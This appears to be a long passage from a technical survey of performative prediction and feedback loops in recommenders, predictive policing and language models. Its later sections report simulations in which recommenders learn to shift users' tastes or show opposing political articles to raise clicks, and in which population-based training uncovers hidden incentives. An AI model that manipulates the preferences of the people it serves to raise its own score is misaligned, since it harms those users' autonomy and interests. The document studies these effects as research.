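Behaviour can become more uniform even if tastes stay fixed. Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with constant tastes, with ten new items arriving at each step. They compared six recommenders, including a random one and an ideal one that knew each user's true tastes. They paired each user with the user whose profile in the recommender was most similar, and measured how much their choices overlapped. When a recommender trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above its level under the ideal recommender and then fell back.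 When it retrained at each of 90 steps, the overlap kept growing under every method except the random and ideal ones, without a matching increase in how much users benefited from the items. The users who benefited least were generally those whose choices overlapped most with their partner's.

Winecoff, Sun and colleagues replicated this study in *Simulation as Experiment* (2021) and found that part of its result depends on how users are paired. Retraining can change Chaney and colleagues' pairs because it changes the profiles used to form them. When Winecoff and colleagues instead paired users by their true tastes, a change to one line of code out of hundreds, two of the recommenders made users less alike than the ideal one did. The results were averages over 400 trials, so chance is unlikely to explain them. Both ways of pairing are reasonable, so the general claim that retraining makes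 users too similar is less secure than the original simulation suggested.

The studies are also hard to combine because their definitions differ. Winecoff and colleagues point out that Jiang and colleagues measure how one user's interests change over time, while Chaney and colleagues compare different users. Recommendations could broaden each person's choices and still make people more alike. *T-RECS* (2021) offers a common simulation tool for such comparisons and uses it to reproduce Chaney and colleagues' study.

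The answer also depends on whether a study compares users at one moment or follows them over time. The online-shopping simulation by Barlacchi and colleagues suggested that the feedback loop widens the range of goods each customer buys. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) revises this conclusion. It simulates two years of monthly retraining with eight recommenders, using Amazon purchases and listening records from the music site Last.fm. At the end of the simulation, users who relied more on recommendations generally spread their consumption more evenly. But with reliance held fixed, individual diversity fell over time under every recommender on both datasets.

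The recommender may not be the main cause of this decline, because the trend was similar at all levels of reliance on it. The rule for users' own choices also favours familiar items, since 80% of the items they consider are popular overall or ones they have often chosen before. Users became markedly more alike on Amazon but hardly at all on Last.fm, where there were far fewer users and their listening was spread over many more artists.

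### People who leave and incidents that go unrecorded

A population can also change because dissatisfied people leave, even if nobody's taste changes. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives an example much like the one with two genres. One group of users wants a prediction of −1 and another wants 1, but the model must give everyone the same number $\theta$. A user who wants $z$ has a loss of $(\theta-z)^2$, and a share $e^{-\text{loss}}$ of each group stays for the next round. Equal numbers of new users join both groups. Retraining sets $\theta$ to the average of what the current users want.

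At $\theta=0$ both groups have a loss of 1, and 37% of each group stays. This fair outcome is unstable. If one group is slightly larger, $\theta$ moves towards the value that group prefers, more of its members stay, and the next model moves further in the same direction. Near the fair point, each round multiplies the imbalance by about 1.1. Eventually $\theta$ approaches the value that one group prefers, and only about 2% of the other group stays each round. The model's average loss is then very low, because few of the people it serves badly remain in the data.

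In a simulated classification task, two equal groups began with similar accuracy, but random fluctuations made them unequal, and after 500 rounds almost no data came from one of them. Hashimoto and colleagues prevented this by training the model to do well on the users with the highest losses, without needing to know who belonged to which group.

They also tested this method on an autocomplete system for tweets in African-American and Standard-American English. 1,000 crowd workers tried systems trained on different mixtures and said whether they would keep using them. The researchers then simulated the resulting changes in the user base. Their method raised retention among the minority from 70% to 85% and lowered it only slightly among the majority. The workers stated their intentions, so the study did not observe anyone leaving.

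Groups that start out balanced can also become unequal without any chance fluctuation. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes a platform where a new user immediately replaces anyone who leaves. The population starts balanced but settles with too many users from the group that is more interested in the platform's content. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the feedback loop in a similar example had no initial bias to amplify.

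In predictive policing, the data can lock in a pattern while crime itself stays the same. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models one officer who visits one of two areas each day. The probability that the officer visits an area equals its share of the recorded incidents, and only the visited area can add a new record.

If both areas have the same crime rate, the share of visits each receives settles at a random level that depends on the initial records. For example, if the records start with 60 incidents in the first area and 40 in the second, the first area's share will usually settle within ten percentage points of 60%. If the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to the first area and 11% of visits to the second, nearly all visits eventually go to the second area.

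Ensign and colleagues also simulated two areas of Oakland, using historical records and estimates of drug use. Sending police in proportion to estimated crime would put about 57% of them in the area with the higher estimate, but in the simulation that share rose to 100%. Reports from residents reduce the error because they do not depend on where the police go. If residents' reports and police discoveries have equal weight, the model's formula gives a final share of about 60%.

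Their remedy is to discard some of the records. If police go to an area 90% of the time, the system drops 90% of the incidents they discover there and 10% of those from the other area. In the simulations, the estimates then appeared to converge to the true crime rates. This works because, in the model, visits do not alter crime rates and the system knows how often police visit each area. It also assumes that police discover crime at its true rate, which Ensign and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption. Such a correction would not help the platform with two genres. After adjusting for how often it showed each genre, the platform would still correctly estimate that 80% of users like A.

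### Lasting changes that do no harm

A change that retraining preserves may still be good for people. If genre A is opera, its growing audience may have learned to hear things in it that they missed at first. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, stress that the changes a system causes in its own data are not inherently bad. A collision warning, for example, should get the driver to brake and so make its own prediction false. They also don't want to prevent changes in preferences that come from good arguments or evidence. They distinguish a system with no incentive to change people's preferences from one with an incentive to keep them as they are, which could hinder ordinary learning. Chaney and colleagues make a similar point about behaviour, noting that even ideal recommendations would lead people with similar tastes to some of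 the same things.

Harm is easier to identify when people come to hold a false belief. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, model a language model that learns from its users' beliefs and passes back a combined opinion. Users treat this opinion as independent evidence, although it partly repeats what they told the model. Let $N-1$ be the number of users, $\lambda_1$ the weight that the model gives to each user's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each user gives to the model's. The group almost surely fails to reach the truth if

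$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2>1.$$

Above this threshold, repetition increases people's confidence in early errors faster than new observations can correct them. With 100 users, the threshold is exceeded if both weights are above 0.1. Below the threshold, the effect of repetition fades and everyone eventually learns the truth from their own observations.

Qiu and colleagues also used a language model to simulate 100 users who consulted a shared adviser on contested political and social questions. On the one question for which they show the full distribution, opinions began in two camps and were highly concentrated after 200 rounds. The simulation leaves out much that could break the loop, such as fact-checking and sources of knowledge independent of users. In records of real conversations with GPT models, the variety of ideas in users' messages dropped after some new versions appeared, but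 in other cases it increased over time.

Tastes have no such truth to be compared with. On the platform that settled on genre A, 30% of the users like A but would have liked B if the platform had always shown both genres equally. They now nearly always see something they like. The 20% who still like B almost never do, which clearly harms them, judged by their own present tastes. Whether the 30% have lost anything depends on facts that aren't in the logs, such as whether they would return to B if they saw more of it, and whether they would approve of the change if they knew how it came about.

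## Can a learner find the optimal policy, and at what cost?

Retraining never counts what a new policy would do to the environment, so a learner that wants the optimal policy has to estimate this effect too. Write $\pi_\theta$ for a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$. The gradient of the performative value, which gives its slope with respect to each parameter, has two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta V(\pi_\theta,\pi_\theta)=\underbrace{\nabla_1 V}_{\text{actions change}}+\underbrace{\nabla_2 V}_{\text{environment changes}}$$

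Here $\nabla_1V$ is the effect on value of choosing different actions in the current environment, and $\nabla_2V$ is the effect of the environment's response on the value of the current actions. Retraining uses only $\nabla_1V$, so it stops when no change of actions would increase the value in the current environment.

In the earlier example with actions $a$ and $b$, playing $a$ with probability $\theta$ makes $b$ more rewarding. Per step, $\nabla_1V=-2\varepsilon\theta$ and $\nabla_2V=\varepsilon(1-2\theta)$. At the stable policy, $\theta=0$, the first slope is zero and the second is $\varepsilon$. At the optimal policy, $\theta=\tfrac14$, the slopes are $-\varepsilon/2$ and $\varepsilon/2$, which sum to zero.

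The logs of a single deployment can be enough to estimate $\nabla_1V$, but not $\nabla_2V$, because they come from only one environment. To estimate $\nabla_2V$, the learner has to compare several deployments or assume a model of how people respond.

### Methods from prediction

Suppose a shop sells $10-2p$ units at price $p$. If demand stayed fixed, a higher price would always bring in more revenue, so small steps along $\nabla_1V=10-2p$ raise the price until it reaches 5 and nobody buys. Adding the effect of price on demand, $\nabla_2V=-2p$, to the gradient leads instead to 2.5, the price that maximises revenue.

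*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduced performative gradient descent for such problems. The learner must know the general form of the data, for example a bell curve with a fixed spread, but not how its mean depends on the model. The learner first takes a few ordinary gradient steps and records the mean after each one. It uses the differences to estimate how fast the mean changes with the model, which gives the missing term. If the shop sells 8 units at a price of 1 and 7 units at 1.5, demand falls by 2 units per unit of price. At 1.5, the two terms of the gradient are 7 and −3, which sum to 4. With steps of a tenth of the gradient, the price rises to 1.9, then to 2.14, and approaches 2.5.

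If the step between two prices is very small, measurement error swamps the difference in demand, but if it is large, the estimate averages over any curve in the response. For a model with one parameter, Izzo and colleagues show that progress stops after about $\delta^{-4/5}$ deployments if each measured mean can be off by $\delta$. That is about 40 deployments for an error of 0.01, ignoring constants. With more parameters, estimating all the slopes requires at least as many earlier deployments as there are parameters.

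In a simulated spam filter, where spammers adapt to the filter, the method had about 9% lower loss than gradient steps that ignore the response. In a simulated regression problem, its loss was less than a tenth as large as theirs. Both simulations drew their data from normal distributions, as the method assumes. A follow-up, *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, adapts the method to populations that take time to respond.

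Even with a correct gradient, a learner can get stuck at a stationary point that is not optimal. Miller and colleagues give conditions under which the loss after deployment is convex, so that every stationary point is optimal. In the earlier notation, the sensitivity must be at most $\kappa/(2\beta)$, half the threshold below which retraining converges. Their theorem also requires that any fixed model's loss on the data produced by deploying an average of two models is no higher than its loss on a mixture of the data produced by deploying each.

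In some problems, the loss is convex no matter how strongly people respond. Miller and colleagues give an example of forecasting an election margin, where predicting a landslide keeps voters at home and shifts the actual margin in proportion to the forecast.

When the loss is convex, the learner can use methods that need only the measured loss of each deployed model, but these are typically slow. Miller and colleagues therefore propose learning the response first. The shop would try several prices, fit a line to demand and calculate the best price from that line. They prove that this two-stage approach needs far less data than the generic methods when the response has this simple form. The calculated price depends on the accuracy of the fitted model, and a line fitted to prices between 1 and 2 may predict demand at 4 poorly.

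### When following the gradient is enough

The same difficulty arises with policies. In the earlier example of listeners who come to like whatever they hear most, the performative value per track is $\theta^2+(1-\theta)^2/2$, where $\theta$ is the share of jazz. Its slope, $3\theta-1$, is negative when $\theta$ is below 1/3, so a service that starts with 20% jazz and follows the full gradient will end up playing only pop. That earns 0.5 per track, while playing only jazz would earn 1.

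Chen and Huang's entropy penalty, which adds $-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ to the reward at every step, can remove such traps. Their main theorem concerns this penalised value, written $V_\lambda$ below. For any two policies $\pi_0$ and $\pi_1$,

$$V_\lambda(\pi_1,\pi_1)\le V_\lambda(\pi_0,\pi_0)+\frac1D\max_{\pi}\,\langle\nabla V_\lambda(\pi_0,\pi_0),\,\pi-\pi_0\rangle-\frac{\mu}{2}\|\pi_1-\pi_0\|^2.$$

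The middle term is the largest first-order gain from any move away from $\pi_0$, and $D$ is the smallest share of discounted time that any policy can spend in any state. If $\mu \ge 0$ and no move gives a first-order gain, no policy has a higher penalised value than $\pi_0$. Optimisation theorists call this property gradient dominance.

The number $\mu$ measures whether the penalty outweighs the environment's response. If only the rewards respond, and they respond linearly,

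$$\mu=\frac{D\lambda}{1-\gamma}-\frac{4\,\epsilon_r\sqrt A}{D^2(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions and $\epsilon_r$ the sensitivity of the rewards. In the jazz example with $\gamma=0.9$, this requires $\lambda$ to be at least about 45. A direct calculation shows that 0.75 is already enough to leave a single stationary point.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Share of jazz in the optimal penalised policy | Reward per track without the penalty |
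|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 91% | 0.83 |
| 2 | 60% | 0.44 |
| 45 (theorem) | 50.3% | 0.38 |

The learner reaches a good policy from any start when the penalty weight is $\lambda=0.75$. But with the weight the theorem requires, it gets less reward than it would by playing only pop, because the penalty discourages the lopsided playlists that would change the audience most.

The condition becomes harder to meet in larger problems. With ten states, four actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and a reward sensitivity of 0.001, $\lambda$ must be at least 80, even if every policy divides its time equally among the states. In the resulting policy, no action is more than about 15% more likely than another, whatever the rewards. If the transitions also respond to the deployed policy, no penalty is large enough unless their sensitivity is below about $7\times10^{-7}$, because a heavier penalty also increases the effect that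 a change in transitions can have on the penalised value.

### Testing small variations

Chen and Huang's algorithm does not need to know how the environment responds. It deploys two slightly different policies and compares their values. Since each policy acts in the environment it has produced, the comparison includes both terms of the gradient. The estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{S(A-1)}{2N\delta}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(\hat V_\lambda(\pi+\delta u_i)-\hat V_\lambda(\pi-\delta u_i)\Big)\,u_i,$$

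where $S$ is the number of states, $\hat V_\lambda(\pi)$ is the measured penalised value of deploying $\pi$, and $\delta$ sets the size of the variation. Each $u_i$ is a random direction of length 1 whose entries add up to zero in every state, so the action probabilities still add up to 1.

For instance, in the two-action example with $\varepsilon=0.2$, a learner at $\theta=0.1$ could deploy $\theta=0.11$ and $\theta=0.09$. Without a penalty, their values per step are 0.51716 and 0.51476. Dividing the difference by 0.02 gives 0.12, the exact slope at $\theta=0.1$.

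Measuring such a small difference takes a lot of data. If each reward is either 0 or 1, about 350,000 rewards under each policy would reduce the standard error to half the difference. Testing 0.15 and 0.05 instead would need only about 14,000 each. Larger variations are easier to measure, but in most problems they make the estimated slope less accurate, and they expose people to policies further from the current one.

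The learner then takes a step of the Frank–Wolfe optimisation method. It forms a target policy that, in each state, gives every action a small minimum probability and adds the rest to the action with the largest estimated slope. It then moves the current policy a fixed fraction of the way towards this target. The minimum is necessary because the slope of the entropy penalty grows without limit as a probability approaches zero. Chen and Huang prove that every stationary policy gives each action more than some fixed positive probability, so a small enough minimum excludes none of these policies.

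If $\mu \ge 0$, the algorithm can get as close as desired to the optimal penalised policy. The number of policies it must evaluate grows slightly faster than the inverse fourth power of the permitted error, so halving the error takes more than 16 times as many evaluations, each about four times as accurate.

Chen and Huang tested the method in a simulation with five states, four actions, $\gamma=0.95$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The reward for an action equals the probability with which the policy takes it, and the transitions also depend on the policy. Both their algorithm and repeated retraining started from the uniform policy, which takes each action a quarter of the time. All actions then have the same reward, so the uniform policy is stable and retraining never changed it. The new algorithm found better policies. The paper plots the results but gives no final figures, though the possible gain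 can be calculated. Before the penalty, the uniform policy has a total reward of 5, while always taking the same action in each state gives 20.

The theorem does not explain this success. The uniform policy is a stationary point of the penalised performative value, with a value of about 18.9, but a policy that takes one action 90% of the time in every state has a value of about 20.6. If $\mu$ were at least zero, no policy could have a higher value than a stationary point. The algorithm probably left the uniform policy because its step depends on which action has the largest estimated slope, not on how large that slope is, so even a tiny estimation error would move it away.

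### A policy gradient with the response included

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, calculate the gradient from the deployed policy's own data, with the help of a model of the response. Their method, PePG, extends policy gradient algorithms, which are standard in reinforcement learning. It starts from a formula for the difference in value between a new policy $\pi$ and an old one $\pi'$:

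$$V(\pi,\pi)-V(\pi',\pi')=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\Big[A_{\pi'}(s,a)+\Delta r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}\Delta P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_\pi(s')\Big].$$

Here $d(s,a)$ is the time the new policy would spend on each state-action pair in the old environment. The advantage $A_{\pi'}(s,a)$ is how much better action $a$ is in state $s$ of that environment than the old policy's average choice. $\Delta r$ and $\Delta P$ are the changes in rewards and transitions, and $V_\pi(s')$ is the value of state $s'$ once the new policy has changed the environment. The advantages add up to the learning term from the earlier identity. The remaining terms make up the steering term, now split between rewards and transitions.

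In the earlier example of listeners who stay for another track with probability 0.9, a service that earns 1 per track has a total value of 5.26. Suppose more adverts would raise earnings to 1.2 per track but eventually lower the probability of staying to 0.8. The learning term is $5.26\times0.2=1.05$, so retraining favours the adverts. The steering term is $5.26\times0.9\times(-0.1)\times4.29=-2.03$, where 4.29 is the total value after the change. Together, the two terms lower the service's total value by 0.98.

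For small changes of policy, the same reasoning gives a gradient:

$$\mathbb{E}\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\Big[A(s_k,a_k)\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_k\mid s_k)+\nabla r_\theta(s_k,a_k)+\gamma V(s_{k+1})\nabla\log P_\theta(s_{k+1}\mid s_k,a_k)\Big].$$

The term with $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ is the ordinary policy gradient, $\nabla_1V$, and the other two terms make up $\nabla_2V$. If the service moves gradually towards more adverts and both effects grow in proportion, the ordinary and full gradients point in opposite directions, with values of 1.05 and −1.44.

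Basu and colleagues write the transition part with the advantage $A(s_k,a_k)$ in place of $\gamma V(s_{k+1})$. Taken literally, that part averages to zero, because the advantage does not depend on the next state and the changes in the next-state probabilities sum to zero. The formula above uses the value of the next state, as Chen and Huang's derivatives do. PePG avoids the problem by estimating the advantage from the rewards that follow each step, which do depend on the next state.

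In each round, PePG deploys the current policy, records trajectories and fits a value function to the rewards. It then averages the three parts of the gradient over the trajectories and takes a step. It needs no extra deployments to test variations of the policy, but it needs $\nabla r_\theta$ and $\nabla\log P_\theta$, which describe how the environment would respond to other policies. In their main analysis, Basu and colleagues obtain these gradients by assuming a specific formula for the response, in which rewards are proportional to the policy's parameters, up to a limit, and the same parameters determine which next states become more likely.

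*Performative Policy Gradient* (ICML 2026) claims in its abstract that the method converges to optimal policies, but its theorem guarantees only that at least one policy produced during training has a value within a fixed distance of the optimum, plus an error that shrinks with more rounds. The fixed distance is of order $1/(1-\gamma)$, as is the total value that any policy can earn. With $\gamma=0.9$, rewards between −1 and 1, and the environment responding to deployment as strongly as the paper's simplified bound allows, the proof leaves a gap of about 14, while the values of any two policies can differ by at most 20.

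The remaining gap shrinks if the transitions respond less to the deployed policy. Basu and colleagues suggest, without proof, that some gap may be inherent in performative reinforcement learning. Chen and Huang prove that it isn't when the penalty dominates the response, at least for the penalised objective.

Basu and colleagues tested PePG on an eight-by-eight version of the earlier grid world, with a follower that adapts immediately. They ran each method for 1,000 rounds, with 100 journeys per round, and repeated every run 20 times.

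| Method | Reported value after 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|
| PePG without a penalty | about 18 |
| PePG with an entropy penalty | about 11 |
| Mixed delayed retraining (Rank and colleagues) | about 5 |
| Retraining from samples (Mandal and colleagues) | near 0 |

These values can't be discounted sums of the payoffs that the paper lists. Those payoffs are all penalties, and even if the hazard penalty of 0.5 were a gain received at every step, the total would be only 5. The ranking may still be right, but the size of PePG's advantage is uncertain. The follower's behaviour also doesn't fit the formula in the main theorem. PePG's occupancy measure was still changing by about 0.01 per round at the end, while retraining from samples had practically stopped changing.

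### The cost of experimenting on people

Evaluating a policy on a real platform means deploying it and waiting for people to respond, while a simulation takes only computing time. With the settings of Chen and Huang's experiment, the algorithm evaluates 2,000 policies in each of 401 rounds, or about 800,000 policies. If listeners took a month to adapt to each policy, testing them one after another would take about 67,000 years.

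A service could test the 2,000 policies in each round on separate groups of listeners, which would cut the time to 33 years. But this works only if the groups don't influence each other. If listeners follow what is popular across the whole service, a policy tested on one listener in 2,000 will hardly change what is popular, so the test will miss most of the policy's effect. Izzo and colleagues mention an approach that gives each person in a sample a different model, but in their own setting everyone receives the same model.

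Shorter tests save time but can get the sign of the gradient wrong. In the advert example, the extra revenue arrives at once, while listeners lose patience gradually. If only a fifth of the change in staying has appeared when the test ends, the estimated gradient is about $1.05-0.50=0.55$ instead of −1.44, and the service adds more adverts. A very short test measures little more than $\nabla_1V$, which retraining already uses.

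Comparing two variations also assumes that testing the first does not affect the results of the second. If a month of repetitive playlists changes listeners' tastes, the service will test the next policy on listeners with those changed tastes. Dropping the first policy because it performed badly may not restore their earlier tastes.

PePG and the two-stage approach reduce the need for such tests by modelling the response. The learner then depends on the model being right about policies that nobody has tried. If the service wrongly assumes in its model that adverts don't affect whether listeners stay, the full gradient it computes is the same as the ordinary one.

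Either way, a learner that estimates $\nabla_2V$ has estimated how to change its environment to raise its own score. For the shop, this is only the slope of demand. For a recommender, it can include which recommendations would shift users' tastes in ways that earn more. Each step along the full gradient uses this information, so the learner can influence people without having that as a separate goal.

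Testing variations of a policy measures only their total effect on the score, so the learner can't tell whether a policy did better because it suited its users or because it changed them. A platform could separate the two effects by estimating $\nabla_1V$ from its logs and subtracting it from the measured gradient. The remainder would be the part of the next expected improvement that comes from the users' response.

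## How can an optimal policy gain by making users easier to satisfy?

An optimal policy can beat a stable one only through its effect on the environment. When the environment consists of users, one such effect is to make their tastes more alike, so that the same recommendations please more of them. The earlier platform with two genres can gain this way if the genres differ in appeal. Suppose that the share of users who like genre A is now

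$$p=0.3+0.6x.$$

where $x$ is again the probability of showing A. So 30% of users always like A, 10% always like B, and the tastes of the other 60% follow what they see. The platform still earns 1 whenever a user likes what it shows, but this time there is no penalty.

Showing only B is stable because it earns 0.7, while the same users would give A only 0.3. But showing only A earns 0.9 once tastes have adjusted. This is the optimal policy, because the performative value, $1.2x^2-x+0.7$, curves upwards and so is highest at one end of the range. Showing only A is also stable, but retraining that starts from showing only B never reaches it.

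Switching from B to A has a learning term of −0.4, which is the loss under the old tastes, and a steering term of 0.6, which is the gain from the change in tastes. The net gain is 0.2. The platform gains because its users have become more alike, with the share holding the majority taste rising from 70% before the switch to 90% afterwards.

The 30% who always liked A are better off, and the 10% who always like B are worse off. The remaining 60% like what they see under either policy, although they would have objected to the switch beforehand. A platform that could tell its users apart would get a reward of 1 by showing each of them the genre they already like, so in this example changing people increases the reward only because the platform treats them all the same.

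### How far ahead the learner looks

If tastes change gradually, the switch leaves the platform worse off at first. Suppose tastes move a quarter of the remaining distance to their final values each month.

| Month after switching to A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of users who like A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| Total gain so far over showing B | −0.40 | −0.65 | −0.79 | −0.84 | −0.83 | 0.08 |

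A learner that plans 11 months ahead would keep showing B, but one that plans 12 months ahead would switch. The learner only has to predict future rewards correctly and add them up, without any explicit goal of changing users' tastes.

Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions. They consider a person with two possible sets of preferences and a system that can irreversibly switch them from one to the other. If the best average reward after the switch is higher than the best without it, every optimal policy causes the switch once the planning horizon is long enough. The theorem assumes the system scores each step by the person's preferences at that step, as recommenders generally do.

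A system with a short horizon can still have an incentive to influence users. Clickbait raises engagement at once and erodes users' trust later, so a system that optimizes only the next step's reward will choose it, while one with a longer horizon may not. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon therefore discourages influence that eventually lowers the reward, but encourages influence that raises the reward only after a delay.

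### Recommenders that plan ahead in simulation

Some of the same researchers had already simulated a recommender that plans ahead. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) represents tastes and items as directions on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is 1 if the two directions match and −1 if they are opposite. The simulated users start with tastes near 130°. At each step they choose an item from the recommender's list, form an expectation of future lists and then tend to adopt tastes that the lists they expect would satisfy. The rule for how tastes change adapts an economic theory in which people partly choose their own preferences.

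By design, users also choose more consistently when their tastes are near 80° and, above all, near 270°. Consistent users are easier to serve, so a recommender can get the most reward from users at 270°, even though a user who still has the starting taste would rate an item there at about −0.77.

Two recommenders were trained with the same algorithm. One optimized only for the next choice, and the other also optimized for later engagement, with a discount factor of 0.99. The long-horizon recommender shifted users' tastes strongly away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-horizon recommender shifted tastes in the same direction, but less. Under a random recommender, tastes stayed more spread out and drifted towards the other region.

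| Engagement, judged by | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Users' tastes at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 |
| Their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 |
| The tastes they would have had under a random recommender | 2.01 | −1.09 |

The pattern matches the two-genre example. The long-horizon recommender earned 1.78 more when scored by users' current tastes, but 2.07 less when scored by their initial tastes. The larger change in tastes accounts for the 3.85 difference.

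A real platform cannot observe its users' tastes or the rule by which they change, so Carroll and colleagues tested whether it could learn the rule from its logs. They generated 10,000 interaction histories of ten steps each under a mixture of older recommenders, and trained a neural network on three quarters of them. The network estimates a user's current tastes from their past lists and choices. An assumed formula turns those tastes into probabilities for the next choice, and training adjusts the network until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. To predict the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it produce a list, sampled a choice from the predicted probabilities, added both to the history and repeated the process.

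The network ranked the recommenders correctly but overestimated the long-horizon one's engagement. Measured by users' initial tastes, its estimate was 1.28, while the true figure was −0.08. A long-horizon recommender trained entirely on the network's simulated users also changed the original users' tastes, scoring 6.40 by their current tastes and −1.24 by their initial tastes. So a platform could train this behaviour into a recommender using old logs, before deploying it to anyone.

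The size of these effects is weak evidence about real platforms. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which a long-horizon learner would act on the incentive, and they caution that real tastes change in more complex ways.

A recommender of political news can reach the same result in a different way. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that shows a user 30 articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. In the simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side makes users more likely to click on articles from their own. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on studies of polarisation but greatly simplified it.

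The recommender learned to begin with left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed a left-wing user's leaning. It then showed mostly right-wing articles, which the user rarely clicked, before returning to left-wing ones. A strongly left-wing user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so showing a right-wing article instead loses 0.3 expected clicks. Each later left-wing article can gain at most 0.35, because the simulation caps the chance of a click at 75%. The tactic therefore increases total clicks only if enough articles remain to make up the loss. The recommender used such tactics on every type of user except the centrist.

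Kasirzadeh and Evans say that a recommender exploits user tampering if the same training would have produced a different policy in a world where recommendations did not affect preferences. Taken literally, this definition also covers repeated retraining. In the earlier lock-in example, the retrained recommender ended up showing A 99.7% of the time only because its own recommendations had changed users' tastes.

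### Changing users without an incentive to do so

Repeated retraining changes users' tastes but does not reward a policy for changing them. In the two-genre example, if the platform starts by showing A half the time, 60% of users like A, so retraining switches to A and that share rises to 90%. If it starts by showing A 30% of the time, 48% of users like A, so retraining switches to B and the share falls to 30%, leaving 70% who like B. The starting point therefore determines whether 90% or 70% of users end up liking the genre they are shown. A learner with an incentive to change tastes would favour the 90% outcome from both starting points.

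Krueger and colleagues studied how such an incentive can appear without any change to the stated objective. They call an incentive hidden if the system would not learn to act on it, even with unlimited training, and revealed if it would. They designed two small tests to distinguish these cases.

In one test, the task is to predict two numbers, and the best prediction for each is always 0. But predicting more than 0.5 for one of them makes the other exactly predictable in the next round. That prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but reduces the error later.

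The other test is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous action:

| Reward | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives 0.5 more reward at the current step than cooperating, but always defecting gives −0.5 per step while always cooperating gives 0. In this report's terms, always defecting is stable and always cooperating is optimal. A learner that aims only at the current reward should defect, and it passes the test if it does.

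Ordinary gradient-based learners passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a form of meta-learning, in which one learning process adjusts another. It runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed the tests, and failure was more common when replacements were more frequent. Each learner's own updates still favoured defection, but learners that had been cooperating had better scores when the algorithm chose which ones to copy.

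Failures occurred even when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the previous step, and so is more likely to be receiving the benefit. The same correlation can mislead a single learner. In three of five runs, a Q-learning agent meant to maximise only the current reward kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last action often receives 0 for cooperating after cooperation and −0.5 for defecting after defection, but it rarely switches actions and so sees few of the comparisons that favour defection.

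As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that the benefit of cooperating went to the next learner to arrive. This reduced the failures to nearly the level of ordinary learners, although cooperation still reached about 20% with ten learners and selection after every step.

The remedy did not work in the larger simulation, a news recommender. Showing an article increases a user's interest in its topic, and users of each type become more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, and both users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Below 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused less change than ordinary learners, so the incentive seemed to affect only fairly capable recommenders. Users in this simulation would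 have changed under any recommender, and the experiment shows only that the training method affected how much they changed.

A company can apply similar selection without using population-based training. Suppose the two-genre platform shows only A in one country and only B in another, and after a year adopts whichever policy has the higher current score. It will choose A, which scores 0.87 to B's 0.70, even if every model it has trained optimizes only one month ahead. Rewarding long-term results directly and following the full gradient from the previous section have the same effect.

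According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), recommender systems in industry usually predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, then show the items with the best predictions. The paper also describes work at Spotify on rewards that unfold over months, based on the hypothesis that recommendations help users largely by forming recurring listening habits. This longer-term objective rewards the service for changing what its listeners regularly do, although a listener may want a habit of returning to a good podcast.

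### How much a platform can gain by steering

A firm's performative power, the largest average change it could cause in participants' data, limits what it can gain by steering. Let $z(u)$ be the current data about participant $u$, and let $z_f(u)$ be what the data would be if the firm took action $f$. For $n$ participants, the definition by Hardt and colleagues amounts to

$$P=\sup_{f}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u=1}^{n}\mathbb E\big[D\big(z_f(u),z(u)\big)\big],$$

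where $f$ ranges over the actions open to the firm and $D$ is a chosen measure of distance. The definition does not require knowing what the firm wants or which market it is in.

If the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of change in the data, steering can add at most $LP$. The learning term cannot be positive at a stable policy, so the total gain over that policy is also at most $LP$. In the two-genre example, let $z(u)$ be 1 if the user likes A and 0 otherwise, which gives $L=1$. Starting from only B, the platform can change the tastes of at most 60% of its users, so $P=0.6$. Steering adds the full 0.6, but the platform loses 0.4 as measured by the old tastes, so the total gain is 0.2.

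Competition can make this gain disappear. Suppose users divide their time equally between two such platforms, both of which show only B. If one switches to A, the share of users who like A rises only to 60%, so the switch lowers that platform's score from 0.7 to 0.6. If both switch together, each scores 0.9. Neither would then gain by switching back on its own, because its score would fall to 0.4.

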